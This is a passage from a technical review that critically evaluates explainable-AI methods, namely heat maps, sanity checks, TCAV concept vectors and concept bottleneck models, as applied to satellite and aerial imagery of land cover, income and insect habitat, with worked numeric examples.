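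For example, suppose a pixel adds 1 to the score through one unit and subtracts 3 through another, while the rest of the image adds 5. The score is 3, and the pixel's true contribution is −2. The positive-only rule drops the −3 and divides the score in proportion to the 1 and the 5, so the pixel receives +0.5.

*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022) tested heat maps for a convolutional network using black-and-white images of circles and squares. The network was just over 99% accurate at deciding which shape covered more area. In a correct heat map, measured relative to a blank image, every circle pixel counts toward the answer "circles" and every square pixel counts against it.

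| Method | Correlation with truth, sea temperatures | Correlation with truth, circles and squares (published examples) |
|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | about 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |
| Integrated gradients | about 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |
| LRP, positive contributions only | 0.58 in one example, ignoring signs | 0.1–0.2 |
| LRP, positive-only rule in the convolutional layers and standard rule above them | not tested | 0.8–0.9 |

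So the best method on the shapes was a hybrid that includes the rule that did worst on its own. The gradient-based methods did less well partly because gradients become noisy in deeper networks, where they can differ a lot between neighbouring pixels. The noise was much worse in a network almost twice as deep that counted atmospheric rivers (long bands of moist air) in climate simulations. Mamalakis and colleagues could draw no firm conclusion from that network's gradient-based maps.

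They also subtracted 1 from every pixel in the shape images and adjusted the network's first layer to compensate, so that its predictions were unchanged. The shapes now had the value 0 and the background −1. Input times gradient, integrated gradients with a zero baseline and most versions of LRP then gave the interiors of the shapes no credit, because these methods multiply by the pixel value. Subtracting 1 from the baseline as well fixes the problem for integrated gradients, but input times gradient has no baseline to adjust. In standardised satellite data, it gives zero to any pixel of exactly average reflectance, even if that pixel matters when compared with water or snow.

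The correct answers in these benchmarks come from the rule that generated the data, which the network approximates closely but not exactly. When Mamalakis and colleagues applied input times gradient to the linear regression on sea temperatures, the average correlation fell to about 0.55 because the regression had learned the rule less well. Some of the gap between 0.8 and 1 may likewise come from the network's errors in learning the rule rather than from the method.

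In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three linked equations that are a standard example of chaos, and it reached an R² of 0.9999. Because they knew the equations, they could calculate the true sensitivities and put them into each method's formula in place of the network's gradients. This gave a separate correct answer for the gradient, for input times gradient and for integrated gradients. The network's sensitivities and attributions could be furthest from these answers where its forecasts were best. A network can fit well and still have wrong gradients, because a curve that wiggles within 0.001 of the right line can have a badly wrong slope at almost every point.

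They also found that the methods fell into three groups, each with its own physical reference. With positive and negative signs included, maps from the gradient group and the input-times-gradient group were almost uncorrelated (−0.08 to 0.02), so two heat maps of the same prediction can look unrelated without either being wrong.

### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a test that checks whether a heat map changes when it should, so it doesn't require a correct map for comparison. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recomputed the heat map at each stage. Random weights contain nothing learned from data, so a method whose maps stay the same cannot be showing what the trained network learned. In a second test, they compared heat maps from a normally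 trained network with those from a network trained on shuffled labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, since their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps did not change however many layers the team randomised. This method computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation's maps by Grad-CAM's, failed too. Both methods produce crisp outlines that people find convincing and that closely resemble the output of an edge detector, an image filter that involves no neural network.

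Input times gradient and integrated gradients gave mixed results. A bird in the original photograph was still recognisable in the maps after the team had randomised several blocks of layers, but the rank correlation with the original map, signs included, dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The bird stays visible because the image is one of the factors multiplied to produce the map. The same would happen with a lake. If water reflects 0.02 of near-infrared light and the land around it 0.30, random gradients of similar size everywhere still give values about 15 times larger on land, so the shoreline appears in the map.

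Later work questioned what a failure means. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the outcome depends on the images. If a picture contains one object on an empty background, trained and random networks may both respond mainly to the object, and similar maps would then be correct. The researchers therefore made images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, guided backpropagation marked the relevant object and produced visibly different maps for trained and random networks, so it passed the test, as did the plain gradient. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) supported part of the original result, finding that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified was sensitive to the weights.

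These findings are compatible if the test only shows how a method behaves on the particular images tested. Most satellite scenes are more like the two-object images, because they have several kinds of land cover and no empty background, but a scene of unbroken forest is an exception. The test takes little enough computation that researchers can run it on their own networks and images. Passing it is only weak evidence that a method's maps are correct, since a map can change completely and be wrong both times.

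### Rankings on real land cover

Kakogeorgiou and Karantzalos (2021), in *Evaluating explainable artificial intelligence methods for multi-label deep learning classification tasks*, compared ten explanation methods on networks trained with two public collections of satellite images, BigEarthNet and SEN12MS, in which one image can carry several labels, such as forest and river. They examined straightforward predictions, images with competing labels, and mistakes, using both numerical metrics and inspection. They found occlusion, Grad-CAM and LIME the most interpretable and reliable. LIME divides an image into patches of similar pixels, blanks out random combinations of them and fits a linear model to the resulting scores. None of the three methods gives fine detail, and occlusion and LIME are slow because they run the network many times.

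The most thorough recent evaluation makes that ranking look less certain. In *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) tested five methods, including those three, with ten metrics on three image collections, and also scored a map of random numbers. The scores from four of the metrics on a newer version of BigEarthNet show how much the results depend on the metric. Higher is better in every column.

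| Method | Removal | Stability | Location | Randomised weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Occlusion | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| LIME | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| LRP | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Random numbers | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.26 |

DeepLIFT traces the difference between an image and a baseline back through the layers. "Removal" is the correlation between the value a map gives to a set of pixels and the drop in the score when those pixels are blanked out. "Stability" reflects the largest change in the map when slight noise is added to the image. "Location" is the share of the highest-valued pixels that lie on the right class in a reference map. The last column measures how much more disordered the map becomes in a version of the randomised-weights test.

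On this collection, Grad-CAM was the best real method on five of the ten metrics, DeepLIFT on four and occlusion on one. LIME, one of the three methods that Kakogeorgiou and Karantzalos favoured, was less stable than a map of random numbers on all three collections, and never beat it on the randomised-weights metric. The random map did better than every real method on a metric that gives higher scores to maps that differ between classes, which random maps do automatically.

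The location scores should matter most to anyone who uses a heat map to see where things are on the ground, but they barely distinguish the methods from chance. A random map's score equals the average share of the image that the class covers, here 0.47, and Grad-CAM scored 0.50. Klotz and colleagues blame the metric, because every map scores 1 when one class fills the image. Blur must also contribute, since the images are 1.2 kilometres across and Grad-CAM's grid has only about four cells to a side. On a collection with half-metre pixels and hand-drawn reference maps, Grad-CAM scored 0.74 and random numbers scored 0.59. For Sentinel-2 scenes, overlap with a land-cover map is therefore weak evidence that a heat map is right.

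The removal metric suffers from the baseline problem. In one of Klotz and colleagues' examples, blacking out part of a farmland scene raised the network's confidence in "agricultural land" from 0.90 to 0.99, and with most of the scene black it was still 0.38. A small piece of field is enough to identify farmland. Black patches are also unlike anything in the training data, since some near-infrared light always reaches the sensor and a zero in a thermal band has no physical meaning. Kakogeorgiou and Karantzalos had also used zero, and Klotz and colleagues used it for occlusion and DeepLIFT in the table because it is the usual setting. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of methods on removal tests depends heavily on what replaces the removed pixels, so a different replacement could change the order in the table's removal column.

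Klotz and colleagues also rated the metrics on whether they stay steady under slight noise and react to disruptive changes. The stability metric in the table scored highest, at 0.79 out of 1, and the two location metrics scored lowest, at 0.51 and 0.52. A high rating means that a metric behaves consistently, not that it rewards correct maps. The stability metric, for example, would rate a method as perfectly stable if it marked the same corner of every image.

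The colours in a heat map can also mislead. In another of their examples, a network gave farmland and urban land similar confidence scores in the same scene, but LRP values reached 0.18 per pixel in the town and only 0.02 in the fields. LRP divides a fixed total among the pixels, and the fields covered more of them, so the town's brighter colours don't mean that the evidence for it was stronger.

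### A location without a name

A heat map without these faults shows which pixels, and possibly which bands, raised or lowered the score relative to a stated baseline. That can be enough to expose a shortcut, such as an "airport" prediction that depends on the blank margin of a scene rather than the runway. It can also help researchers choose which part of an image to alter in an ablation.

Even a correct heat map does not show what the network responded to at the marked place. If a map correctly marks a riverbank, the cause could be wet soil, a strip of trees, the contrast between dark water and bright land, or a long curved edge, all of which occupy the same pixels. Separate values for each band would narrow the possibilities, because a network that relied only on near-infrared light could not be using the visible colour of the water. But Klotz and colleagues followed common practice and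 added the values for all the bands together.

*What's in an Earth Embedding?* (2026) reports this difficulty with SatCLIP, a model trained to match satellite images to their coordinates. In scenes of the Congo and the Amazon, the heat maps highlighted rivers and the edges of water. They were much harder to interpret in scenes of the Atacama and African deserts, and the researchers concluded that such maps are less reliable over uniform land cover. In cities, the maps tended to highlight roads and waterways but were still difficult to read, so the team cut out the highlighted patches and grouped the ones that looked alike. A person can then look for what the patches in a group have in common, but naming the group is still a matter of judgement.

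Some properties have no location for a heat map to mark. A wealth estimate might depend on how evenly houses are spaced, and a heat map could colour every house without revealing that the spacing mattered. For a model built on embeddings, such as a corn-yield model that takes AlphaEarth's 64 numbers as input, integrated gradients gives only one value per dimension. At most, it could add to Ma and colleagues' finding by measuring more precisely how much the model depends on A05. To connect A05 with anything on the ground, researchers need examples or measurements of a concept that they collected independently of the network.

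## Concept vectors in models of income and insect habitat

To use concept vectors, a researcher starts with a named concept, such as "hedgerow", collects images of hedgerows, and measures whether a network's output rises when its features shift towards the ones those images produce. With a heat map, a person has to name the concept after seeing which places are marked. Two groups have tried concept vectors on overhead images of landscapes, one with models of income and urban liveability and the other with models of aquatic insect habitat.

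### How TCAV works

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the method as Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV. It requires a trained network, some images of the concept (30 were enough in some of their experiments) and some random images. The researcher runs both sets through the network up to a chosen layer and records the activations there, which gives a list of numbers for each image. The researcher then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of lists. The concept activation vector is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary, pointing toward the concept's side. The classifier works as a linear probe, so its accuracy on new images indicates whether the concept can be recovered from that layer.

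The next step tests whether the output depends on that direction. Let $f(x)$ be the layer's activations for image $x$, let $h_k$ be the rest of the network up to its score for class $k$, and let $v$ be the concept vector scaled to length 1. The sensitivity is the directional derivative

$$S(x) = \nabla h_k(f(x))\cdot v,$$

the rate at which the class score changes as the activations move a small step along $v$. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which this is positive:

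$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}.$$

Suppose the layer has two features, the hedgerow vector is (0.6, 0.8), and the class "insect present" has five images.

| Gradient | Sensitivity | Positive? |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.6 | yes |
| (0, −1) | −0.8 | no |
| (1, 1) | 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 | yes |
| (−1, 0.5) | −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2 | no |
| (0.2, 0.1) | 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.2 | yes |

Three of the five sensitivities are positive, so the score is 0.6. The image with a sensitivity of 1.4 counts as much as the one with 0.2. A concept that raises every prediction by a negligible amount therefore scores 1, higher than the 0.4 for a concept that greatly raises 40% of predictions and slightly lowers the rest. Kim and colleagues mention using the magnitudes instead, but they wanted a score that is easy to read.

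Any set of images, even a random one, produces a vector, and a meaningless vector can get an extreme score. If only a linear readout follows the layer, the gradient is the readout's weights, which are the same for every image. A random vector then scores exactly 0 or 1, and only the average over many such vectors is near 0.5. So Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random images, and use a t-test to check that the average score differs from 0.5. This guards against an unlucky draw of random images, but not against a flaw in the concept images, which stay the same throughout. If all the hedgerow images were taken in the evening, a vector that partly represented long shadows could easily pass the test.

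### Income in Paris and liveability in Dutch cities

*Contrastive Pretraining for Visual Concept Explanations of Socioeconomic Outcomes* (Obadic, Levering and colleagues, 2024) applied TCAV to aerial images of Paris and 13 Dutch cities. The Paris dataset has 18,446 images, each 200 metres across with 20-centimetre pixels, paired with average household income estimated from 2015 tax returns. The Dutch dataset has 51,781 images, each 500 metres across with one-metre pixels, paired with a liveability score that combines 100 factors.

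They expected concept vectors from an ordinary network to be ambiguous, because ordinary training does not arrange the features to suit a later search for concepts. Before testing any concept, they therefore trained a 50-layer convolutional network, ResNet-50, with a contrastive method called Rank-N-Contrast, which sorts embeddings by the outcome. Take an image of an area where households earn €30,000. Its embedding should be more similar to that of a €32,000 area than to that of a €50,000 area. For images $i$ and $j$ the training error is

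$$-\log\frac{\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}{\sum_{k\in S_{ij}}\exp(s_{ik}/\tau)},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of their embeddings, $\tau$ is a scaling constant, and $S_{ij}$ contains every image whose income is at least as far from that of $i$ as $j$'s is. The error is small when $j$ is much more similar to $i$ than the other members of $S_{ij}$ are. After this training the team froze the network and fitted a linear readout.

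In Paris the R² on test images was 0.65, compared with 0.55 after ordinary training. For Dutch liveability it was 0.49 either way. Obadic and colleagues suggest that liveability is harder to sort because it combines so many factors. The data split may also matter. The researchers assigned the Paris images to training and testing at random within income bands, so most test images probably have close neighbours in the training set, and some of the gain could come from better recall of neighbourhoods. The Dutch data came with a geographic split.

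The seven concepts came from FLAIR, a collection of French aerial images with land-cover labels. Patches for water, natural vegetation, agriculture and impervious surface (such as paving) each needed more than 90% cover of that type. The three residential concepts differed in building cover: more than 90% for dense, 40–60% for medium and 10–30% for sparse. Vegetation or farmland made up the rest of the medium and sparse patches. For each concept, a linear classifier separated its images from 500 images of the other six.

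The team matched each city image to the concept whose vector was most similar to the image's embedding. In Paris, medium residential areas and impervious surfaces were associated with low to middle incomes, and vegetation with high incomes. In the Dutch cities, medium residential areas were at the lower end of the liveability scale, vegetation was at the upper end, and impervious surfaces covered a broad range in between. After ordinary training, the concepts did not fall into clear ranges of income or liveability. Sensitivity to vegetation was low in the poorest and least liveable areas and rose with income and liveability. Obadic and colleagues attribute this to the lack of access to nature in well-paid urban neighbourhoods.

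The neat intervals result partly from the training. Once a network has sorted embeddings by income, images of any concept must fall somewhere in that order, and the vegetation vector will point towards the incomes the network associates with greenery. The vector's direction therefore reveals that association, but it is weak evidence that the network represents vegetation separately from income. However, the classifiers distinguished the concepts better after the contrastive training than before it, so sorting by income can't have erased all other information.

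The rise in sensitivity is harder to accept, because the team replaced the plain gradient with integrated gradients, which also multiply by the size of each feature. Suppose the readout's weights are (2, 1) and the vegetation vector in the layer that feeds it is (0.6, 0.8). A step along the vector raises every prediction by 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero features nevertheless give a sensitivity of 2 × 1 × 0.6 = 1.2 for an image with features (1, 0) and 1 × 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 for one with features (0, 3). If the published sensitivities come from that layer, they cannot mean that extra greenery would raise the prediction more in a rich area than in a poor one. The team also rescaled positive and negative values separately, so their plots don't show whether the effect is large.

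Vegetation's score may also reflect something that tends to appear with vegetation. Suppose a network has one feature for roads and one for buildings, images of roads average (1, 0.8) on them, and random images average (0.2, 0.2). The difference between the averages is (0.8, 0.6). An income model that uses only the building feature has the gradient (0, 1), which gives a sensitivity of 0.6 before scaling for every image. Because the sensitivity is always positive, "road" scores 1 even though the model ignores roads.

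In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) produced this error on purpose and called it entanglement. They made images of coloured, textured shapes in which only triangles were ever red, although triangles could have other colours. A network trained on these images recognised all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so it probably did not rely on colour, yet "red" got a high TCAV score for that class. When red and triangle always occurred together, their vectors were almost as similar to each other as repeated estimates of the red vector were. They recommend comparing the vectors of related concepts before interpreting any score. In Paris, that could show whether "vegetation" overlaps with, say, large plots or distance from a railway, but not which of them the income model uses.

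Borrowed concept images can also differ in resolution from the images being studied. A house ten metres wide spans 50 pixels in the French collection and ten in the Dutch images. Obadic and colleagues point out that objects lose their shape as resolution falls, and that the meaning of a geographical term can shift between studies and cultures. They still see an advantage in TCAV because it needs no concept labels from the study area, unlike models with built-in named concepts, such as the scenery models in the next section.

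### Fifteen landscape concepts and two kinds of insect

De la Brosse, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *A High-Resolution Landscape Dataset for Concept-Based XAI*, collected their own concept images. They put out 234 sticky traps at five farmed sites in France for two weeks in April 2024 and recorded whether each caught at least one stonefly (Plecoptera) or caddisfly (Trichoptera). Both insects live in fresh water as larvae and disperse over land as adults. A drone recorded five spectral bands, from blue to near-infrared, and a laser scanner measured the height of the ground and anything on it. The researchers trained networks to predict insect presence at each trap from the data for the surrounding square, about 41 metres across.

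The team used images from the same flights to cut out 653 patches for 15 concepts, with 20 to 50 per concept, and 1,450 random patches. Tree cover hides many streams, ponds and wetlands, so they located these from hand-drawn maps of the water network. In such patches, a neural network may be able to detect little except the plants growing over the water. The team used official registers to tell crops apart and to separate organic from conventional fields.

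The researchers tested three networks: Cerberus, a small convolutional network with three branches for patterns of different sizes; a ResNet-50 pretrained on photographs; and PicoViT, a small transformer. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a network scores a random patch with the insect higher than a random patch without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. For stoneflies, the AUC was 0.88 for Cerberus, 0.90 for the ResNet-50 and 0.72 for PicoViT. For caddisflies, it was 0.79, 0.75 and 0.66, in the same order.

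The researchers computed the concept vectors with Robust TCAV, a variant that Martin and Weller proposed in 2019. The original software, according to *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025), fits a linear support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the widest gap between the concept images and the random images. Robust TCAV instead subtracts the average activations of the random images from those of the concept images. The two methods can produce very different vectors. If hedgerows raise feature 1 and leave feature 2 alone, but both features share the same noise, a good classifier subtracts feature 2 from feature 1 to cancel the noise. The normal to its boundary is then close to (0.71, −0.71), while the difference of averages is close to (1, 0), which matches the change hedgerows cause. *ConEx* (2026), a recent method that draws heat maps for concepts, also subtracts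 averages because this is less sensitive to disturbances in the data.

De la Brosse and colleagues computed each score 500 times, drawing 500 of the random patches each time. The averages for the class "present" are below. A score above 0.5 means the concept tends to raise the prediction.

| Concept | Stonefly, Cerberus | Stonefly, ResNet | Stonefly, PicoViT | Caddisfly, Cerberus | Caddisfly, ResNet |
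|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedgerow | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Isolated tree | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Woodland | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Wetland | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Stream or ditch | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Pond or lake | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.97 |
| Permanent grassland | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Temporary grassland | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
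| Road | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Building | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Wheat | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Maize | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Other cereals | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Organic crop | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Conventional crop | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.35 |

The table omits PicoViT's caddisfly scores because they were 0.00 or 0.01 for every concept except ponds (1.00) and maize (0.80). The team attributed these scores to an unreliable network and disregarded them.

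For each insect, the remaining networks put 12 of the 15 concepts on the same side of 0.5. The exceptions for stoneflies are hedgerows, temporary grassland and woodland. De la Brosse and colleagues describe woodland as positive in every network, but PicoViT gives it 0.13. Agreement on 12 of 15 concepts would be well above chance if the concepts were independent, but they are not. Hedgerows, woodland and isolated trees all contain trees, and most of the crop concepts overlap, since a wheat field is also either organic or conventional. Networks that had learned only to separate tall or permanent vegetation from everything else would agree nearly as well.

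### Seventeen patches out of twenty

The scores are imprecise because the test set has only 48 patches, of which about 20 have stoneflies and 23 have caddisflies. A score of 0.85 is 17 patches out of 20, and 0.65 is 15 out of 23. If the patches are treated as independent, the 95% range is about 0.62 to 0.97 for the first score and about 0.43 to 0.84 for the second, so none of the ResNet's caddisfly scores of 0.65 rules out a neutral influence. Traps at the same site resemble one another, which makes the ranges wider still. The published training, validation and test sets also add up to 284 samples from 234 traps, a discrepancy that is unexplained.

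The published significance test does not measure this uncertainty, because its 500 repetitions vary only the random patches and reuse the same 20 or 23 test patches. Every score passed at the 5% level. The hedgerow score for caddisflies in Cerberus, for example, averages 0.44 with a standard deviation of 0.14. Over 500 runs, that average is nearly ten standard errors below 0.5, but it corresponds to about 10 of the 23 test patches, where 0.5 would be 11.5.

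Most of the scores for each network also take one of just two values. For stoneflies, the ResNet gives 13 of the 15 concepts either 0.90 or 0.10. This would happen if the gradients lay close to a single line, pointing one way for 18 patches and the opposite way for two. Every concept vector would then score 0.90 or 0.10, depending on which of the two directions it was closer to. Woodland and isolated trees both score 0.90, but one could still matter ten times as much as the other.

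The ResNet's values are also odd because only averaging and a linear readout follow the layer that the team chose. Every image should therefore have the same gradient, and every concept should score 0 or 1 in each run. Values of 0.90 and 0.10 would make sense if the program took the gradient for whichever class the network predicted, instead of always taking it for "present". The 0.90 would then be the share of stonefly patches that the network classified correctly, which is plausible given its AUC. PicoViT's caddisfly scores also fit this explanation, because they are close to zero for most concepts in both classes, as they would be if the network gave every patch the same label. This is a guess from the published figures, but anyone can check it in the public code. Even if it is right, whether a concept scores above or below 0.5 still carries some information, since most predictions are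 correct.

### Which results count as errors

Much of the pattern matches what ecologists expect. The models associate trees, wetlands and permanent grassland with suitable habitat for the insects, and crops with unsuitable habitat, which agrees with research showing that pesticides and fertilisers harm these groups. De la Brosse and colleagues also ranked the concepts for the ResNet alone, using a version of TCAV that compares them in pairs. Organic crops ranked above conventional ones for both stoneflies (9th against 13th) and caddisflies (10th against 13th), although their ordinary TCAV scores were the same. The team takes this as support for the view that organic farming is better for biodiversity.

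Other results are unexpected. Both insects emerge from water, yet ponds and lakes count strongly against a prediction of stoneflies in all three networks. The team attributes this to the sensors, because laser scanners have trouble with water and trees hide it from the camera. Roads and buildings favour a prediction of caddisflies, for which the team suggests a new ecological hypothesis. But in Cerberus they also raise the prediction of "absent" (0.80 for roads and 0.98 for buildings), so they do not clearly favour either outcome.

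Each of these explanations is reasonable on its own, but together they leave almost no result that could have counted against the method, because mismatches can be attributed to a weak network, a sensor problem or a discovery. The choice of one setting carries the same risk. Robust TCAV normally ignores sensitivities below 0.05, but the team lowered the cut-off to zero because this gave "more ecologically relevant insights". In their comparison, 27 of 75 results fell on the same side of 0.5 for both "present" and "absent" with the normal cut-off, and 12 did with a cut-off of zero.

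With the normal cut-off, the ResNet's caddisfly score falls from 0.65 to 0.02 for roads and to 0.28 for buildings, so the proposed hypothesis rests partly on very small sensitivities. A weak influence can be real, as the team argues, and 0.05 is an arbitrary cut-off. Researchers could set a less arbitrary one using vectors fitted to two sets of random patches, before comparing the scores with the ecology.

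In one check that could have failed, the team trained separate networks to recognise seven of the concepts. Each concept raised the prediction of that same concept, with scores from 0.62 for temporary grassland to 1.00 for hedgerows, roads, wheat and conventional crops. This shows that the patches contain usable information, but not whether a network trained on insects represents the same concepts.

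### What a vector is compared with

A concept vector depends as much on the images without the concept as on those with it. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) make this explicit in *Concept Activation Vectors* for vectors computed as a difference of averages, $v = \mu_{\text{concept}} - \mu_{\text{other}}$. Any change in the average of the other images shifts the expected vector by the same amount. Suppose a layer has a feature for greenness and one for wetness, and wetlands average (0.8, 0.8). Against random patches of farmland at (0.3, 0.3), the wetland vector is (0.5, 0.5). Against patches of forest at (0.9, 0.2), it is (−0.1, 0.6). If an insect model's gradient is (1, −0.5), changing only the comparison images from farmland to forest changes the model's sensitivity to wetland from +0.25 to −0.40.

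Schnoor and colleagues showed that they could alter a concept vector in an image classifier to push the scores of chosen classes towards 0 or 1. Changing the formula for the vector offers limited protection. They proved that a newer method, FastCAV, gives exactly the same direction as the difference of averages when the two sets are equally large, and that ridge regression with a heavy penalty gives a direction close to it.

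A better remedy is to choose the comparison images deliberately. Nicolson and colleagues tried this with a network that detects melanoma. When they compared medical concepts with random skin images, the classifiers were only 50–65% accurate. Accuracy rose to 60–75% when they used images that experts had labelled as lacking the concept. For the insect networks, a wetland vector would represent wetland more specifically if the comparison patches showed dry ground with similar tree cover. The random patches come from the same farmed sites, so the vector they produce captures whatever distinguishes wetlands from average French farmland.

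### Layers, positions and retrained networks

Vectors for the same concept also differ between layers. Adding 1 to a value of 3 before a ReLU adds 1 after it, but adding 1 to −2 changes nothing after it, so a fixed step before the ReLU doesn't produce the same step after it for every image. Nicolson and colleagues proved that an exact match requires a very special relationship between the layers, which training is unlikely to produce. In a ResNet-50 trained on photographs, stripes counted in favour of "tiger" and "leopard" at a late layer but had no clear influence at earlier ones, although classifiers detected stripes with more than 96% accuracy at every layer tested. Across 16 concepts and six classes, the influence usually had the same direction at different layers, but 14% of the combinations showed substantial disagreement.

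They advise testing several layers. The insect study tested only one layer per network, near the output in the ResNet and in the middle of PicoViT, so PicoViT's low score for woodland could be due to the choice of layer as well as the network.

A concept vector can also encode where the concept appears in the image. A convolutional layer has separate activations for each cell of its grid, and TCAV joins them into one list. Nicolson and colleagues fitted one vector to images with stripes on the left and another to images with stripes on the right. For a class defined as "striped triangles on the left", the left-hand vector scored high and the right-hand one often did no better than random vectors. They recommend computing the length of the vector's portion in each cell, since very unequal lengths show that the vector depends on position. In the insect study, every concept patch has its concept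 at the centre. This isn't a problem in the ResNet, because it averages over the cells after this layer, so they all have the same gradient. PicoViT's middle layer keeps positions separate, so its "road" vector may partly represent a road through the centre of the image, which is where the trap is in the insect images.

TCAV scores can vary widely even between networks of the same design. For the master's thesis *Simple Synthetic Data as Source Domain for Transfer Learning to Remote Sensing*, Shaw (2022) trained 35 copies of a 16-layer convolutional network to sort aerial images into urban, suburban and rural. All had the same settings, and all classified every test image correctly. He then computed TCAV scores for simple graphic concepts, such as coloured stripes and arcs, along with images of the three classes. The standard deviation of the scores across the 35 networks averaged 0.24 to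 0.42, depending on the layer and the class, and the highest possible value is 0.5. Some networks gave completely opposite results from the rest.

Drawings of stripes look nothing like aerial images, and each class came from a single area, so the networks could have used many different cues to classify the images correctly. Concept scores for hedgerows may vary less between networks trained to predict insect habitat. But networks with equal accuracy can still have different concept scores, and a finding about roads and caddisflies would be more convincing if retrained networks gave the same result.

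### Softer votes and concept regions

Using more images usually makes the vector steadier, but the score can remain unstable. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the way the score counts signs. When a concept has almost no influence, its sensitivities are close to zero, and a tiny change in the vector flips them from negative to positive. This seems to happen with the ResNet's stonefly score for streams and ditches. Its average of 0.79 and standard deviation of 0.28 would fit a score of 0.90 in about six runs out of seven and 0.10 in the seventh, so there may have been no run with a score near 0.79.

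Schnoor and colleagues replace each image's yes-or-no vote with $\Phi(\alpha S(x))$. Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero, and $\alpha$ sets how steeply it rises. In the example with five images and $\alpha = 1$, the votes are 0.73, 0.21, 0.92, 0.42 and 0.58, and their average gives a score of 0.57 instead of 0.6. The two images with sensitivities of ±0.2 now count as nearly neutral. They also derive a value of $\alpha$ for which, under a Gaussian model, the vote can be read as the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. They advise using all the available images to compute one good vector rather than dividing them among many noisy ones.

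A single direction may not be able to represent some concepts. In the insect study, temporary grassland includes both recently sown fields and meadows up to five years old. Suppose sown fields have the embedding (0, 0), established meadows have (1, 1), and other land has either (1, 0) or (0, 1), with all four embeddings equally common. No straight line separates temporary grassland from the rest, and the difference between the two groups' average embeddings is (0, 0), which has no direction.

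*Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) represents a concept as a region of the embedding space, which can have several separate parts. A nonlinear classifier learns where examples of the concept are common, and the score for a class is the share of its examples whose embeddings fall inside the region. The correlation between these scores and the true share of examples that showed each concept was 1.00 for handwritten digits, 0.99 for heartbeats and 0.86 for birds, compared with 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52 for TCAV scores.

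That comparison favours regions, because TCAV is not designed to measure how common a concept is. A region score does not use the gradient, so if all the stonefly patches contain trees, "tree" can score 1 even in a network whose predictions do not depend on trees. Regions are a better test of whether a concept is recoverable, but they do not test whether the network uses it, which TCAV attempts to do. De la Brosse and colleagues plan to try regions on the insect networks.

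If the wetland examples are mostly wooded, neither regions nor softer votes can separate trees from wetlands. Separating them requires examples of open marsh and of trees on dry ground, or simulated measurements.

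## Scenery models built on named landscape concepts

A concept vector depends on how a trained network represents wetlands or roads. Researchers can instead choose the concepts first and build a network that scores each one and bases its predictions only on those scores. One group has done this since 2019 with models that estimate how beautiful people find British landscapes.

### From image to concepts to score

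Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave the design its usual name. One part of the network, $g$, turns an image $x$ into one score per concept. Another part, $f$, turns those scores into the prediction $f(g(x))$ and has no other access to the image. Joint training minimises

$$\sum_i \Big[L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\,y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x_i),\,c_{ij}\big)\Big]$$

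where $L_Y$ penalises errors in the target $y$, $L_{C_j}$ penalises errors in concept $j$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. If $\lambda$ is close to zero, this is an ordinary network whose middle layer has no reason to match the names. Researchers can also train $g$ on the concept labels alone and fit $f$ afterwards, either to $g$'s scores (sequential training) or to the true labels (independent training).

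If $f$ is a linear readout, each weight is the change in the prediction when that concept's score goes from 0 to 1 and the others stay the same. Suppose a scenery model has a constant of 4.4 and weights of +2 for mountains and −1 for roads. A photo that scores 0.9 for mountains and 0.5 for roads gets 4.4 + 1.8 − 0.5 = 5.7. If someone notices that the "road" is really a river, they can set the road score to 0, and the prediction rises to 6.2.

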